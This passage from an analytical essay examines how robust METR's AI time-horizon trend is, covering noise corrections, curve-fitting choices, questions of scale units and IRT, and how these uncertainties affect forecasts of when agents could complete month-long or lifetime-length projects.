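Second, the latest horizons are shorter than the old trend would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon should have reached 68 hours by November, or 43 hours if we start from Barry's noise-corrected figure. On the new tasks, it was at most 27 hours. If these tasks were mostly long and easy, horizons should have jumped above the trend. But this comparison doesn't show how steeply difficulty rises with task length. The new tasks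 could be harder than the old ones at every length, yet their difficulty could rise more slowly with length, which would lower the horizons and shorten the doubling time.

A direct check would compare the difficulty of the new tasks with their human times, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the older suite.

### Which claims survive

Some claims about progress depend much more than others on how METR measures task length. The table shows how each claim would change if every task really took humans twice as long as METR's figure, or if difficulty rose only half as fast with length.

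| Claim | Human times twice as long | Curve half as steep |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents is more able | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| When agents first complete a particular task | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Doubling time | Unchanged | Halved |
| One agent's 50% horizon | Doubled | 4 hours becomes 16 in the earlier example |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Unchanged | One quarter becomes one sixteenth |

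#### The order of agents

The ranking of agents is the safest result if the gap between them is clear and the work is similar. It depends on which agents complete more of the same tasks, and neither error in the table changes that.

The ranking of AI systems is less reliable across different kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on these tasks.

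#### Growth since 2019

Estimates of long-run growth are also robust. Over many doublings, steep and flat parts of the curve partly cancel out, and an error at one end of the range has little effect on the average. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, treating human times as uncertain changed the doubling time by less than 10%. BRIDGE's doubling time of about six months adds less support than it seems to, because its minutes come from METR's tasks.

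The evidence so far supports growth on self-contained tasks, mostly in software. That growth is exponential only when ability is measured by task length in minutes. The same agents' abilities rise along a nearly straight line on an item response theory (IRT) scale, and neither description is more correct.

#### The recent acceleration

Claims that progress has sped up rely on fewer agents and on the longest tasks, where human times are least certain. The best horizon rose from 59 minutes to about 12 hours between early 2025 and early 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. Barry's correction for noise lowers the later figure to 7 hours 38 minutes and barely changes the earlier one. The doubling time is then 4.1 months, still much shorter than seven months.

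Gaps in the data add to the uncertainty. METR says its published horizons do not cover all of the most capable systems. When it last updated the page, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. One missing record-holder can noticeably change a trend measured over only a few doublings.

Measures that don't use human time also show an acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for an index of benchmark scores at Anthropic. METR thought AI itself had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence of this. A flatter conversion curve can't explain the result, because the index doesn't convert ability into minutes.

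The acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained AI systems in both fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. This is no reason to doubt that the gains in programming are real.

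#### The horizon of a single agent

A single horizon estimate is much weaker evidence than the trend. In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry analysed Claude Opus 4.6's results in about a dozen ways. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2.

A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten METR's fitted curve. This lengthens a strong agent's 50% horizon, because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve. Barry tried several remedies. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, because even people fail at trivial tasks about once per 100 to 200 attempts. Another gives all agents the same slope.

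| Method | 50% horizon | After correction for noise | 80% horizon | After correction for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| With a ceiling of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Same slope for all agents | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

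Before the correction, the methods give estimates from 8.4 to 12 hours (calculated from Barry's corrected figures and the percentage changes given with them). After it, the estimates range from 6.8 to 7.9 hours. Much of the disagreement between curves therefore seems to come from how sensitive each one is to errors in the human times. The closer agreement is encouraging, but all four corrections assume the same amount of noise, so an error in that assumption could make them all wrong.

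METR also corrected a mistake in its own calculation, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep slopes that made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

#### The 80% horizon

The 80% horizon is harder to estimate because it depends on the slope as well as on the 50% horizon. Moss and Barry use similar statistical models, yet one got a result above METR's and the other got one below. In a comment on Moss's essay, Barry agrees that the average should include unusually hard tasks of each length. Barry attributes part of the difference from METR to how the data were selected, and adds that the 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too.

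METR notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because in METR's formula the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by a factor that depends only on the agent's slope. If slopes stay about the same from agent to agent, the two horizons must grow at similar rates. If all agents had the same slope, the two horizons would have identical doubling times whatever the data.

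### Whether ability has equal units

Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If every minute represented the same amount of ability, Lewis points out, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all the AI research that led to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings, about as large as the step from 2 minutes to 5.

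Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may have more to do with how long tasks take people than with how AI improves. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and the person's ability. A child who hasn't memorized the multiplication table needs a little longer than an adult to work out one product, but an adult without training might need weeks for a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour. If this is generally true, steady growth in an agent's ability produces exponential growth in its horizon.

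IRT does not settle how fast AI is progressing either. Its units depend on the S-shaped curve that links ability to success, and other curves can fit the same results while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Designers also choose tasks to separate current AI systems, so the tasks are not neutral. Even a perfect scale for success on benchmark tasks might relate irregularly to the ability people care about.

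One answer is that the Rasch model has a meaningful unit, because one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis accepts this where the model fits, but replies that the unit measures the odds of completing the tasks in the suite, which is narrower than ability.

Many useful claims about the pace of AI progress do not require a scale with equal units. The date when an agent first completes a given project half the time is the same on every scale, and so is the order of agents. Even a sudden change in speed still shows up after a smooth change of scale. For example, ability might rise by 1 unit a month until January and by 2 units a month afterward. If a new scale counted each unit near the January level as three, the rates just before and after January would become 3 and 6 units a month, and progress would still have doubled in speed.

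A change of scale can make steady progress look as if it is gradually accelerating, though, and a scale with a sharp bend can make it look as if it suddenly sped up. Lewis suspects that METR's suite has such a bend where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. The share of tasks that agents completed began to rise faster around 2024, once it passed about 25%. Success on HCAST tasks may respond more sharply to ability because each task combines many steps. An agent whose success rate per step improves from 97% to 99% gains two points on a single-step task, but its success rate on a task of 20 such steps rises from 54% to 82%.

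This explains a bend in the total score better than a bend in the horizon. If agents halve their error rate per step every seven months, their scores on long tasks will rise sharply, but the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in steps, will still double every seven months. For the horizon to show a false acceleration too, METR's fitted curve would have to misrepresent how difficulty rises from one set of tasks to the other. That is possible because METR fits one smooth curve to both.

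Comparing leading developers with those that are a year behind could help distinguish the two explanations. A bend in the scale would make each developer appear to speed up on reaching the same level of ability. If all developers sped up on the same date, at different levels, the bend could not be the cause. If they sped up at the same level, on different dates, the result would be harder to interpret, because developers that are behind may also adopt new training methods later.

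### When length is a poor guide to success

By the slope formula, the same gain in ability makes the horizon grow faster in fields where human time barely predicts success, and where length has no relation to difficulty, there is no horizon to measure. For example, if each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by only 0.15, its horizon grows four times as fast as it would at METR's average slope.

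In much economically useful work, the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it, since Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relation between human time and AI success. Rapidly growing time horizons in such work would be weak evidence of rapidly growing ability, and slow growth would not show that ability had stalled. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty can still be useful there, so an analyst can report ability without converting it into hours.

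The result also limits what METR's software trend implies for other jobs. Even if agents soon complete most month-long software projects, we could not infer that they will complete month-long projects in accounting or management, because length may be associated with different demands in those fields.

### What forecasts inherit

Forecasters use the horizon trend to estimate when AI systems will be able to do very long projects. *METR Time Horizons* used the tenfold annual growth to reach a median estimate of about three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

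Where the trend leads depends partly on its shape. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the agents released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four shapes for the growth of ability: linear, quadratic, a power law, and one that levels off. All four fitted the data equally well. If ability grows linearly, which makes horizons grow exponentially, the 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033. If ability grows quadratically, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032, which barely overlaps the first.

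Moss assumes a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. That assumption is a second source of uncertainty, which the intervals leave out. The next table holds the growth of ability constant and changes only the slope of the conversion curve beyond 27 hours. It starts from METR's figures for November 2026 and counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Curve beyond 27 hours | Doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
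|---|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | 1.8 months | April 2027 | November 2028 |
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Twice as steep | 7.2 months | June 2028 | October 2034 |

The dates for a one-month horizon span 14 months, and those for a 125-year horizon span almost six years. To narrow these ranges much, forecasters would need tasks of the relevant length with known human times, and agents that can complete some of them. Better measurements of today's agents would help little. Nobody can time people on tasks that take a working lifetime, so a 125-year horizon is a label for a high level of ability, not something METR could measure.

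If time horizons start to grow faster than exponentially, it could mean that ability is accelerating or that difficulty rises more slowly with length among the longer tasks. The two can look the same on a graph, but only the first would suggest that AI systems are speeding up AI research.

Even short forecasts are hard to score when the task suite changes. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from new tasks. The older suite might have given a much longer horizon, if it could have measured one that long.

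Data on how companies use their own agents pose a sharper challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate with internal data from OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation, which converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compares the same AI systems, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

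These ratios do not show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. The longer horizons are extrapolated, and METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was little more than an hour. The internal tasks are also messier. If real work carries a fixed penalty, as computer use seems to, a factor of 33 is a lag of five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and forecasts of automation that assume a constant lag will be too early. Part of the slow growth could come from employees giving agents harder work as the agents improve. Testing successive agents on the same sample of real tasks would show how large this effect is.

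Estimating economic effects from a time horizon requires further measurements. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Kwa proposes estimating how much agents speed up research by recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves.
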